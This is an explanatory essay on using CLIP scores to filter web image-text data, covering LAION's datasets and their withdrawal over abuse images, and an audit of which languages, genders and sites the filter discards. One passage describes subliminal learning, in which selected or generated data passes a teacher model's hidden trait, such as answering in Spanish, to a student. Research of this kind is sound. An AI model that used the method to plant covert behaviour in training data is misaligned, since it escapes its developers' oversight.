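# What CLIP Filtering Teaches About Using AI Models to Curate Training Data

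## How one model selects training data for another

Training-data curation means deciding what a machine-learning model learns from. In computer vision, researchers long gathered pictures by hand, and annotators labelled them or threw out the bad ones. Since 2021, builders of large image-text datasets have used CLIP, a model OpenAI released that year, for much of this work. CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match, and the builders keep the high-scoring pairs to train a new model. Language-model developers similarly use current models to select, score, label and rewrite the text that more capable models learn from.

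The pool is the raw collection of web data. The filter model scores that data, and its scores determine what stays in. The successor model trains on what remains.

### Too much to check by hand

People stopped checking training data by hand because the datasets became too large. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) note in *LAION-5B* that human annotation limited two well-known earlier datasets to 330,000 and about 5 million examples. A year later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering data. A person who spent one second on each pair without stopping would need about 400 years to check the pool. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to score roughly 4,000 pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics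 card. At that rate, 300 cards would score the pool in a little over a week.

Web captions are poor, which gives builders a reason to check the pool. Most come from alt-text, the description that a page's author can attach to an image for screen readers or for when the image fails to load. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had only nondescriptive words like "text" or "blank". Site owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search engines, which gives them little reason to describe the picture.

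### What CLIP is

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) from two neural networks trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the version that many filters use). Training aims to bring the vectors for an image and its own caption close together in a shared space.

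The training is contrastive, meaning that it works by comparing right pairings with wrong ones. A batch of N image-caption pairs has N² possible pairings of an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. For each image, the training procedure converts its similarities to all N captions into probabilities, then adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true caption. It does the same for each caption across all N images. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step compared the real pairings with more than a billion wrong ones. The team had first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption, and found matching far more efficient.

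OpenAI built its own dataset to train CLIP because existing collections were too small or too messy. One candidate, YFCC100M, had 100 million Flickr photos, but only 15 million of them had a title or description in natural English. Staff drew up 500,000 search queries, mostly words and phrases common in English Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each, 400 million in all. OpenAI published the model but kept the dataset private. Outsiders who wanted a comparable dataset could still use the model that had been trained on the original. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP as a filter to select an open collection of the same size from Common Crawl.

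The number they used is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the image's vector v and the caption's vector c:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the vectors, so that only their directions count. In theory the score runs from −1 to 1. In practice Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and found that scores mostly lay between 0 and 0.4, so a score of 0.3 is high. (Their own metric, CLIPScore, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread it out. Filters use the plain cosine.)

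### Filtering step by step

First, software downloads the images that have alt-text from archived web pages. Simple rules usually remove duplicates, tiny files and captions of a few characters. CLIP's two encoders then turn each remaining image and caption into vectors, from which the program computes the pair's score. Curators keep either the pairs that score above a fixed threshold (LAION used 0.3, and later 0.28 for English) or a fixed share of the pool, such as the top 30%. The successor model trains on the pairs that remain.

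Here are four invented pairs, with invented scores, and a threshold of 0.28.

| Image | Alt-text | Is the text accurate? | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brown dog leaping for a frisbee | "Brown dog catching a frisbee in the park" | Yes | 0.34 | Kept |
| A hotel on a beach | "cheap flights car hire best beach hotel deals" | Barely, it is advertising | 0.24 | Dropped |
| An old woman shelling beans at a table | "Rosa, the week before she moved to Lisbon" | Yes | 0.19 | Dropped |
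| A bicycle against a wall | "IMG_2041.jpg" | No | 0.15 | Dropped |

The filter does well on the dog, the hotel and the bicycle. The caption about Rosa is true, and arguably the most informative of the four, but nothing in the picture shows her name or her travel plans. Lowering the threshold enough to keep her caption would also let in the hotel advertisement, which scores higher.

CLIP fails in the same way on real captions. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with human preferences on captions for *New York Times* photographs, and the two matched in only 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For a picture of a room, CLIP gave a higher score to a caption about a dining room at *Elle Decor*. People preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, and they were right, since the photograph came from a house tour by that group. Given a plain description and a livelier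 comment, CLIP scored the plain one higher 80% of the time, although people found the comment more engaging in 65% of cases. CLIP is much better at judging literal descriptions. When one noun in a correct caption was swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIP scored the original higher in 87% of cases.

CLIP filtering can also keep a demeaning caption and discard an accurate one. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested two captions on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would keep only the second. They wrote both captions to make this point, so the example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

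Despite these errors, filtering by CLIP score can produce a better model. Gadre and colleagues trained models with identical computing budgets on the full pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and on the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. They then tested the models on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, without training them on the test's own images. Accuracy was 72.3% without the filter and 76.4% with it. Random subsets brought no such gain, so the improvement came from which pairs were kept. This result counts against the view, which Birhane and colleagues criticise under the name "scale beats noise", that a large enough dataset makes careful filtering unnecessary because the bad captions average out. In a smaller run on 1.28 billion pairs, however, models were slightly better at matching images with texts when the data was filtered by simple rules about language, caption length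 and image size instead of by CLIP score.

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that filtering with a pretrained model combines the benefit of cleaner data with the indirect reuse of what the filter model had learned from its own 400 million pairs. This makes the source of the gain harder to identify than it seems. They also say the selected dataset takes on the filter model's limitations and biases along with its capabilities.

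### Four jobs for a model

CLIP only scores examples. A person sets the threshold for keeping them, so selection depends on both the model and the person. Models now also label and rewrite training data.

Data selection means deciding whether to keep each item in the training set. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from reweighting, in which curators adjust how much of each domain (news, code, encyclopedias) a model trains on.

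Scoring assigns each item a number but doesn't determine how that number is used. *Trust the Model* (2025) uses one of the newer alternatives to CLIP, a compact vision-language model that grades image-text pairs from 1 to 10. In a check of about 5,000 pairs, the grades rose with CLIP similarity. The study presents this as confirmation that the grades are sound, but a grader that shares CLIP's mistakes would also tend to agree with it. For text, a large model can rate documents well but costs too much to run on billions of them. Developers therefore train a small model, one kind of quality classifier, to predict the large model's ratings. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes this as student-teacher quality filtering.

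Labelling attaches a category or a judgement to data. The LAION-5B team ran classifiers on CLIP's vectors to tag images that were probably pornographic or otherwise inappropriate, but left most of the tagged images in the dataset so that users could decide whether to use them. In the later stages of language model training, a label often records which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from many such labels to score new answers.

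Rewriting changes the data itself. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes a pipeline that includes all four jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 120,000 documents, and classifiers trained on those ratings scored a Portuguese corpus of about 120 billion tokens (pieces of words) from 0 to 5. The researchers selected a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring subset of 10 billion tokens each. A fairly small language model then rewrote both in four styles, producing about 30 billion tokens per subset. Any model later trained on this text depends on GPT-4o's ratings, the classifiers' imitation of them and the rewriting model's choice of words.

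Auditors have to check filtering and rewriting differently. Items that a filter discards still exist in the pool, so an auditor with access to it can compute a pass rate, the share of a given kind of data that survives the filter. Rewritten text has no pass rate, so an auditor has to compare it with the original, sentence by sentence, to find out what changed.

### How a filter's properties reach the successor

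The most obvious way CLIP shapes its successor's training is by removing data. If CLIP gives a kind of caption low scores, the successor trains on few or no captions of that kind. Not all of the removed data is junk. Useful examples that are hard to learn look much like noise to a model that has not yet learned them, a problem Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider unsolved.

Filtering also increases the share of any group that passes more often than average. If a group makes up a share q of the pool and has pass rate r, and the whole pool has pass rate R, the group's share after filtering is q × r / R. Hong and colleagues repeated the top-30% filter on 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp pool and examined a random sample of captions. English accounted for 35.5% of the sample and had a pass rate of 0.48. By the formula, English rises to roughly 57% of the filtered data, although the filter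 adds no captions. Something similar can happen within one category. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports that among computer-generated pictures for a small image benchmark, those with high CLIP scores lay closer to the typical examples of each class than to the varied ones. A successor trained on the high-scoring pictures gets many typical examples of a class, such as cats, and few unusual ones.

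The last route is through statistical patterns in what a model writes or picks, which are harder to see because no reader would notice them in any single item. The best-known case is subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing number sequences. A student model trained on those answers can acquire the trait. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

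In that experiment the teacher writes the data, whereas filters mostly select from data that already exists. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that selection alone can also pass on a teacher's behaviour, although it had been reasonable to think selection much safer. They took an ordinary set of paired answers with no Spanish in it, instructed a teacher model to respond in Spanish, and used its probabilities to score how well each pair agreed with that instruction. A student trained on the top-scoring pairs answered in Spanish. They attribute this to a tiny correlation between each pair and the target behaviour, which adds up over thousands of pairs correlated in the same direction. Unlike the number sequences, the selected subsets also worked on students from other model families. But the researchers selected for a hidden effect on purpose,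 so their experiment doesn't show whether a filter aimed at quality would produce one by accident.

### From captions to text

Any filter that passes one kind of material less often than another removes some of that material and reduces its share of what remains, whether the data is pictures or prose. Which material loses out depends on how the filter works. CLIP was trained on English captions, compares a short text with a picture, and scores literal description highly. A filter for language-model data has no picture to compare with. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, it judges quality either by a reference signal, such as likeness to a chosen set of good documents, or by another language model's assessment. The purpose can differ as well. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a study of quality classifiers, argues that their main value is in removing bad text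 at scale and warns against selecting a tiny "golden" subset, which would lack diversity.

A text filter may therefore have its own equivalent of the caption about Rosa, an accurate page that scores low because it resembles nothing in the reference set. Developers could not identify such pages from what is known about CLIP. They need to know which findings about CLIP filtering apply to filter models in general and which depend on CLIP itself.

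## LAION: web images filtered with a closed model

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a non-profit organisation, run largely by volunteers, that publishes datasets and models for anyone to use. It used CLIP to filter both LAION-400M, released in August 2021, and LAION-5B, released in March 2022. Anyone could search these datasets to see which images and captions had passed the filter. OpenAI has still not released the data it used to train CLIP, so outsiders cannot search it in the same way. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the LAION datasets as the most common substitute.

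### An open counterpart to a private dataset

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP together with DALL-E, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Enthusiasts tried to reproduce DALL-E but lacked the data. Schuhmann (2021) noted in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that the largest open collections held around 10 million image-text pairs. OpenAI had used 400 million, and LAION set out to close that gap. Its datasets are lists of links with captions and scores, and users download the pictures themselves because others hold the copyright.

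The builders also thought open data would be safer. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues complained that research had "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs". Outsiders who noticed a problem with a model's behavior could not look for the cause in its training data. Beaumont (2022) wrote in the dataset's announcement, *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets*, that open data would let people investigate dangers that might go unnoticed in a closed collection. LAION also published a search page where people could check whether the dataset linked to pictures of them.

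LAION set its thresholds by eye. For LAION-400M, people tried several values and judged how well the captions fitted the pictures. Schuhmann reported that 0.28 and 0.29 often seemed good enough, but the team chose 0.3 to be careful. For LAION-5B, the team lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for captions in other languages, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. Even with these lower thresholds, the filter removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidate pairs and left just under 6 billion. The difference of 0.02 matters because the accurate caption for the astronaut's portrait, which scored 0.28, fails the LAION-400M threshold but exactly equals the English threshold for LAION-5B.

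To check the result, LAION's team looked at 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M and found only three bad captions. This suggests that most of the pairs CLIP kept were good, but it doesn't show how many good pairs CLIP threw out. LAION did not save the unfiltered data for LAION-5B, so to compute pass rates, an auditor would have to rebuild the pool from Common Crawl, and many of the images have since gone offline. Hong and colleagues measured pass rates on the DataComp pool.

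### What people built with it

LAION trained its own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M. One the same size as the filter model scored 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for the filter model. The gaps were bigger on narrower tests. The LAION model was far better at telling car models apart (79.3% against 59.6%). LAION-400M models were worse than OpenAI's at guessing the country where a photo was taken, by up to 8.9 percentage points, at all three sizes compared.

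The filter may have caused some of this, for instance by discarding captions that name a place the picture doesn't clearly show. But OpenAI also collected its pairs differently, using search queries prepared in advance. A researcher would need either LAION's discarded pairs or OpenAI's dataset to separate the two causes.

Developers soon began training image generators on LAION's data. Schuhmann and colleagues list VQ-Diffusion and Google's Imagen among the generators trained on LAION-400M or parts of it. Stable Diffusion, the best known generator trained on LAION data, used parts of LAION-5B. CLIP helped select many of Stable Diffusion's training images twice. About two-thirds of the training steps used an "aesthetics" subset, which LAION had picked from the CLIP-filtered data with a small model that scores images using their CLIP vectors.

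Open data also let people undo another developer's precautions. OpenAI removed images of people and hate symbols from the training data for the public version of its image generator GLIDE, so that version could not draw humans. A LAION contributor trained it further on LAION data and restored that ability. The LAION-5B paper presents this as evidence of the dataset's quality.

The same paper recommends the dataset only for academic research and says nobody should put a model trained on it into production without further curation. The warning had little effect. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

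### Early objections to the filter

Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They welcomed the chance to look inside a kind of dataset that companies normally keep hidden. But they objected to releasing such data under a permissive licence without regard for the people in the pictures, and to using CLIP as the filter.

The LAION team described using CLIP to select training data for CLIP-like models as "data-incest", but did not develop the point. Presumably the worry is that a new model can't learn whatever CLIP fails to recognise. That is a real risk for the discarded pairs, but people wrote the captions that remain, and a new model can learn things from them that CLIP did not know. The 20-point gain in recognising car models is an example.

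Another objection was that CLIP already made offensive associations. In OpenAI's own tests, CLIP had assigned about 14% of the faces labelled "Black" in a test set to offensive categories such as "gorilla". Birhane and colleagues expected the filter to pass such associations on to the dataset. They gave two examples, the astronaut caption and a pair of captions for Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption that described Obama as a former president scored below 0.3, while one that repeated the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya scored above it. Several reasonable descriptions from OpenAI's own demonstration of CLIP also scored below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues argued that such cases matter because they were so easy to produce, but did not measure how often they occur on real web pages.

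They also pointed to CLIP's model card, where OpenAI described the model's intended uses. The card lists AI researchers as the main intended users and puts every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. OpenAI also called for testing on the specific task, because CLIP's performance varied greatly with the categories it had to choose from. LAION could reply that it was doing research and had released the data for research. That defence is weaker for Stable Diffusion, a widely used product trained on data that CLIP had filtered.

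In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP introduces a bias that "cannot be trivially assessed", because the data OpenAI trained it on is closed. They called cosine similarity only a heuristic and accepted that filtering by it might make CLIP's biases worse. They kept the method because it was cheap and worked at the dataset's scale.

### The abuse images and the withdrawal

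*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel started with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be pornographic. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to open them. Thiel then used the vectors of confirmed matches to find similar pictures elsewhere in the dataset, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023).

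LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December, the day before the report was published. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations had supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known images and links, and LAION removed 2,236 links that matched these or Thiel's own list. LAION calls this an upper bound, since many of the links are probably dead, but it covers only material those organisations already knew about. Thiel guessed that the real total could be two to five times what the study had found, partly because so much of the material was ambiguous.

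The CLIP score may have judged the images correctly, since an illegal picture with a fitting caption passes just as a harmless one does. LAION relied on separate safety filters, which also used CLIP, to keep illegal pictures out. For LAION-400M, a program compared each picture's CLIP vector with the vectors of a list of words, some of them sexual. It tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work) if the two closest words were both sexual, and "UNSURE" if only one was. Among pictures with either tag, it deleted those whose captions or vectors suggested children.

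In the hand check of 3,456 pairs, this filter had tagged only 4 of the 12 NSFW pictures. Schuhmann thought the overall rate, below 1%, was too low to be a problem, but 12 in 3,456 would mean roughly 1.4 million such pictures in the whole dataset. That estimate is rough because the sample is so small.

Birhane and colleagues found the same weakness with a word search. Among pairs whose captions contained "desi", a word for people from South Asia, 11,782 also had a term like "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or link. The filter had tagged 164 of these as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. The word list was crude, since "hot" often has no sexual meaning, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

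Thiel told Hendrix that LAION had also chosen some of its search words badly. People who post abuse images don't label them "underaged", and the word names a legal concept, which an image model has not learned to recognise. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

For LAION-5B, the team used CLIP's vectors to train a better classifier, which correctly classified 96% of a 3,000-picture test set. LAION reported after the clean-up that the classifier had rated the overwhelming majority of the abuse images found later as more than 99% likely to be unsafe. Thiel's search had started with high-scoring links, which would favour that result, but LAION's later matching covered the whole dataset. The classifier had therefore worked for most of these images, but they stayed in the dataset because LAION tagged pornographic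 pictures instead of removing them. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on the tagged pictures anyway.

Thiel could do the study only because the dataset was open, and he suspected that closed image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. This supports LAION's argument for openness. But LAION-5B had been public for more than a year and a half before anyone measured the problem. Researchers had reason not to look, because in the United States it is illegal to search for such images, even to report them.

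### Relying on a filter with closed training data

OpenAI had published CLIP's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could run CLIP on any picture and caption. Birhane and colleagues found the Obama example this way. Such tests reveal the faults that someone thinks to look for. With access to the training data, an auditor could also have counted which kinds of pictures and captions CLIP had rarely seen, and tested those first. Outsiders had to guess what the data contained. Birhane and colleagues, for example, suspected that OpenAI had left pornography in it, partly because visualisations of CLIP's inner workings seemed to show some.

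Replacing CLIP with an open reproduction solves only part of the problem. An auditor can inspect the image links and captions used to train LAION's versions of CLIP. But LAION selected those pairs using OpenAI's closed model, so that model's biases may persist in LAION's versions even though their training data is completely open.

Closed language models that rate or label training text are harder to inspect than CLIP was. When developers use OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate documents, outsiders can see neither its training data nor its weights. They can send it test documents through OpenAI's service, but not if the company withdraws the model. Anyone with a copy of the 2021 CLIP model can still recompute LAION's scores. A language model with public weights would also let outsiders recompute its ratings, but its training data would usually remain undisclosed. LAION names Llama, Mistral and Gemma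 as models whose developers published the weights but did not disclose the training data or how they put it together. Developers who use one of these models to rate or label text are in the same position as LAION, which had CLIP's weights but not its training data.

CLIP's mistakes are a poor guide to those of a language model, because a language model reads whole documents and can follow written criteria. Curators can also audit how a closed annotator affects their data without seeing inside it. They can keep the rejected documents and their scores, ask people to rate a random sample of the rejects, and compare the results with a reference independent of the model. The fingerprints from child-protection organisations were one such reference, but LAION-5B was checked against them only after its withdrawal.

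## An audit of CLIP filtering in DataComp

The DataComp team published CommonPool, its pool of image-text pairs before CLIP filtering, along with the CLIP score of every pair. Auditors can therefore count what a filter discards as well as what it keeps. Hong and colleagues used CommonPool to measure which people, languages and websites CLIP filtering removes. They knew of no earlier large audit of this kind for image-text data. Their basic measure is the pass rate, the share of pairs that the filter keeps.

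### Three ways to sort the same pool

Hong and colleagues used the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion pairs. They copied a filter from the DataComp experiments, where Gadre and colleagues had tried several cut-offs and found that keeping about 30% of the pool gave the best models. The filter used ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP than the one used to filter LAION-400M. It kept the top 30% of pairs, those scoring above 0.243, which came to 3.84 million.

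That threshold is lower than LAION's 0.28 or 0.3, but it isn't necessarily more lenient, because the two versions of CLIP score differently. With the smaller version, the top 30% of the same pool begins at 0.281. Auditors should therefore compare pass rates, since the same threshold can be strict with one filter model and lenient with another.

CommonPool has no information about who appears in its pictures, so Hong and colleagues had to infer it. They made separate inferences from the caption, the picture and the web address.

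The auditors searched the captions for a list of words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion that other researchers had used to audit a text filter. After reading some of the matches, they dropped "black" and "white" from the analysis because those words mostly described clothes.

The researchers ran Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, on a sample of 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000. They kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face, so that each gender and age estimate belonged to one person. For the web addresses, they looked at national domains, server locations and types of website.

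Each method has its own weaknesses. A word search misses a woman whose picture has the caption "IMG_2041.jpg". Rekognition labels people as one of only two genders and makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. A website's server may be in a different country from its readers. A pattern that appears with several methods is less likely to come from the faults of one of them.

Using several methods also prevents a wrong conclusion about women. Pictures that Rekognition labelled female passed the filter less often than those it labelled male. But captions that contain "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the average, so someone who checked only captions might conclude that the filter favours women. These captions probably passed so often because they are in English and name something visible, and CLIP gives higher scores to captions with either trait. Pictures of women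 come with many kinds of captions, in many languages.

Hong and colleagues also checked Rekognition's gender labels. They took the CLIP vectors of 597 people in a face database who had stated their own gender and race, and found the seven closest to each CommonPool face. If all seven people had the same gender, they gave the face that label. The two methods agreed on 95.4% of the 5,514 faces labelled this way. Where they disagreed, a person who looked at the pictures agreed more often with the CLIP-based method. That method isn't a fully independent check on the filter, since it relies on CLIP vectors.

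### How pass rates change a dataset

Before filtering, male-labelled pictures outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1%. Afterwards they outnumbered them by 63.9%. Hong and colleagues give the difference between the two pass rates as 3.8 percentage points, and these three figures are enough to work out the rates themselves. If m is the male pass rate and f the female one, then:

m / f = 1.639 / 1.421 ≈ 1.153

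m − f = 3.8 points

f ≈ 3.8 / 0.153 ≈ 25%, and m ≈ 29%

The jump from 42.1% to 63.9% sounds larger than it is. The female-labelled share of these pictures fell from about 41% to 38%.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which the filter discards data at a higher rate when that data is already scarce in the pool. A small group that passes the filter at the average rate keeps its share of the dataset, so scarcity alone does not produce the pattern.

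The CLIP-based labels show the same pattern. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 female-labelled faces (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6%). Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 26% before filtering and by 39% after. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.7-point gap in keep rates runs from about 0.4 to 5 points. Rekognition labelled about twice as many faces, so its gap is less likely to be due to chance.

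The effect on language, which Hong and colleagues measured on a random sample of 100,000 captions, was much larger. Filtering raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. If 300 of every 1,000 pairs survive, as in the whole pool, about 170 of the survivors are in English and 130 are not. Those 130 come from 645 non-English pairs, so the pass rate for all other languages together is about 20%.

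| Group | Share before filtering | Pass rate | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions | 35.5% | 48% | 57% |
| Captions in other languages | 64.5% | 20% | 43% |
| Male-labelled faces | 59% | 29% | 62% |
| Female-labelled faces | 41% | 25% | 38% |

English captions went from a minority to a majority after filtering, although the filter had no rule about language. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates. Among languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, rarer ones tended to have lower pass rates, another example of exclusion amplification.

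The pattern did not hold for race. By the CLIP-based labels, white people appeared in 66.8% of the pictures, but those pictures passed less often than pictures of Black or Latino people. Pictures of Asian people had the lowest pass rate. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. In a test on faces with known answers, the method was right about race 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for Latina women. Still, the result is a reason to measure each group's pass rate instead of assuming that a filter always passes smaller groups less often.

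### Patterns that benchmark accuracy did not show

This filter was a success by the usual measures. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on the same small pool, filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 2.5% to 5.1% and the average score over 38 tests from 0.132 to 0.173. The scores are low because the models saw so little data. They also don't show that the share of English had risen by more than 20 percentage points.

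ImageNet could hardly have revealed what the filter was excluding, because the test uses English category names and just over half of its pictures come from the United States and Great Britain. A filter can remove many pictures from other countries and still improve a model's ImageNet score. Gadre and colleagues did notice the effect on language, because they plotted the share of English captions against the CLIP score. However, the plot is in an appendix, and they did not use it to choose the cut-off.

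In the caption search, captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. Researchers had seen the same pattern in text filters that block offensive language, which often treat these words as signs of abuse or pornography. The cause is less obvious in CLIP, which was never trained to judge whether a text is toxic.

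One possible reason is that sexual orientation is rarely visible. A caption may correctly call the person in a portrait a gay novelist, but like Rosa's move to Lisbon, that fact gives CLIP nothing to match with the picture. Another possible reason is that more of these captions come from pornographic sites that fill their alt-text with search terms. CLIP may also have learned hostile or narrow associations with the words. The pass rates are consistent with all three explanations.

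They also cover only the CLIP filtering step. The DataComp team's safety filters had already removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, and Hong and colleagues warn that such filters may also discard more data from some groups than from others. Captions with LGBTQ+ words could therefore have been removed at a higher rate in both steps, and the audit would count only the removals in the second.

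Some results are weaker than they look. Hong and colleagues searched for common words whose pass rate depended on whether the caption also mentioned men or women. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, and those containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. Hong and colleagues interpreted these gaps as gender stereotyping. But they chose the words with the widest gaps from a longer list, and some wide gaps will appear by chance. Captions containing "Texas" or "comfortable" also passed more often when they mentioned men, and neither word fits an obvious stereotype. For combinations of race, religion and gender, they reported pass rates for groups of as few as 10 captions, and in a group of 10, a single caption changes the rate by 10 points.

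CLIP filtering also favored some kinds of websites over others, an effect that has little to do with identity. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points above the next. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to each other, was also near the top. Filtering thus increased the share of pictures that people make to sell, which matters for disputes about copyright. The high pass rates may well be deserved, since people who sell pictures have good reason to describe them accurately.

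### Biased filter or poor captions?

The same could be true of the other differences. If one group's pictures have worse captions, a filter that works properly should discard more of them. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of accurate captions and 10% of bad ones, regardless of who is in the picture. A group with 40% accurate captions would have a pass rate of 30%, and a group with 30% accurate captions would have a pass rate of 25%. With these invented numbers, an unbiased filter produces a gap slightly larger than the one between men and women.

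Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on sites with good alt-text, which they could not check across millions of pairs. They therefore don't claim that CLIP would treat two otherwise identical pairs differently because of who is in them.

Much of the gap in pass rates between Western and other countries came from language. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the Western advantage became much smaller, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. CLIP learned from English text, so it may give an accurate Japanese caption a low score because the caption is in Japanese.

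Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) by machine-translating the captions of 128 million CommonPool pairs into English and scoring the pairs again. Pairs with originally non-English captions went from a minority of the top-scoring data to a majority, and about a third of the selected pictures changed. Translation should have made little difference if the foreign captions had been bad descriptions.

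The new selection also produced a more accurate model, which reached 32.9% on ImageNet, compared with 31.6% for a model trained on the old selection. Translating the captions without selecting again lowered accuracy to 30.4%, so the gain came from the filter keeping different pairs. Nguyen and colleagues mainly used a model built for filtering, but translation also helped when they filtered with OpenAI's CLIP.

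This is good evidence that the filter had been discarding accurate captions because of their language. Language may not explain the whole gap, though, because translation software can also change captions in other ways, such as smoothing out garbled text, which might raise the score by itself.

Translation can't help with differences between people whose captions are all in English. Another approach is to give every picture a correct label in the same wording, so that the quality of the writing cannot vary. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) did this with photographs of household objects from 63 countries, putting existing human labels into standard phrases such as "This is a photo of a toilet". With the version of CLIP used in the audit, the poorest quarter of the pictures by household income scored 0.259 on average, and the richest quarter scored 0.295.

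With a difference of that size, a strict threshold could remove many more pictures of poor homes than of rich ones, even if every label is correct. Only 10% of CommonPool scores above 0.295, while more than 20% scores above 0.259.

But a correct label can still describe a picture poorly. In the poorest homes, the pictures labelled "toilet paper" included grass, leaves and newspaper. The label describes the object's use, while CLIP compares the label with the object's appearance. Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what the successor is supposed to learn. If it should recognise household objects anywhere in the world, these pictures are among the most useful for training it.

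### A test that would settle it

The most direct test would be to have people judge the captions. Auditors would draw random pairs from each group, including pairs the filter had discarded. Raters who read the language and know the place would decide whether each caption fits its picture, without seeing the CLIP score. The auditors would then compare how often the filter passed accurate captions from each group. If the rates were equal, the original gap would come from differences in caption quality. If accurate captions from one group still passed less often, the filter would be at fault. The auditors would need roughly 2,000 accurate captions from each group to detect a gap of 4 points reliably. That is a lot of reading, but it would cost far less than training a large model.

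The raters would need careful instructions. In *Sieve*, Mahmoud (2024) describes a picture captioned "The Great Sphinx of Giza" that CLIP scored at only 0.25. CLIP gave 0.30 to a picture of a living room whose caption advertised the best places to stay in a New Zealand town. Most people would score the Sphinx pair higher. But raters told to reward only what is visible might reject Rosa's caption, as CLIP does, and the test would then miss the error it was meant to find.

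Auditors could test identity words with less work by taking an accurate caption for a picture of two men at their wedding, scoring it with and without the word "gay", and repeating this for many pictures. Both versions of each caption are true, so if adding "gay" consistently lowered the score more than adding other words did, the cause would be CLIP and not careless captions on websites. Hong and colleagues left causal tests of this kind for later work.

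Equal scores across countries would not prove that a filter is sound. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) studied how image generators depict different cultures. As the models repeatedly edited their pictures, human ratings fell by 44% on average, while CLIP-based scores rose slightly and hardly differed between countries. The study measured the quality of generated pictures, not web captions, but it shows that scores can be similar across countries and still not reflect problems that people notice.

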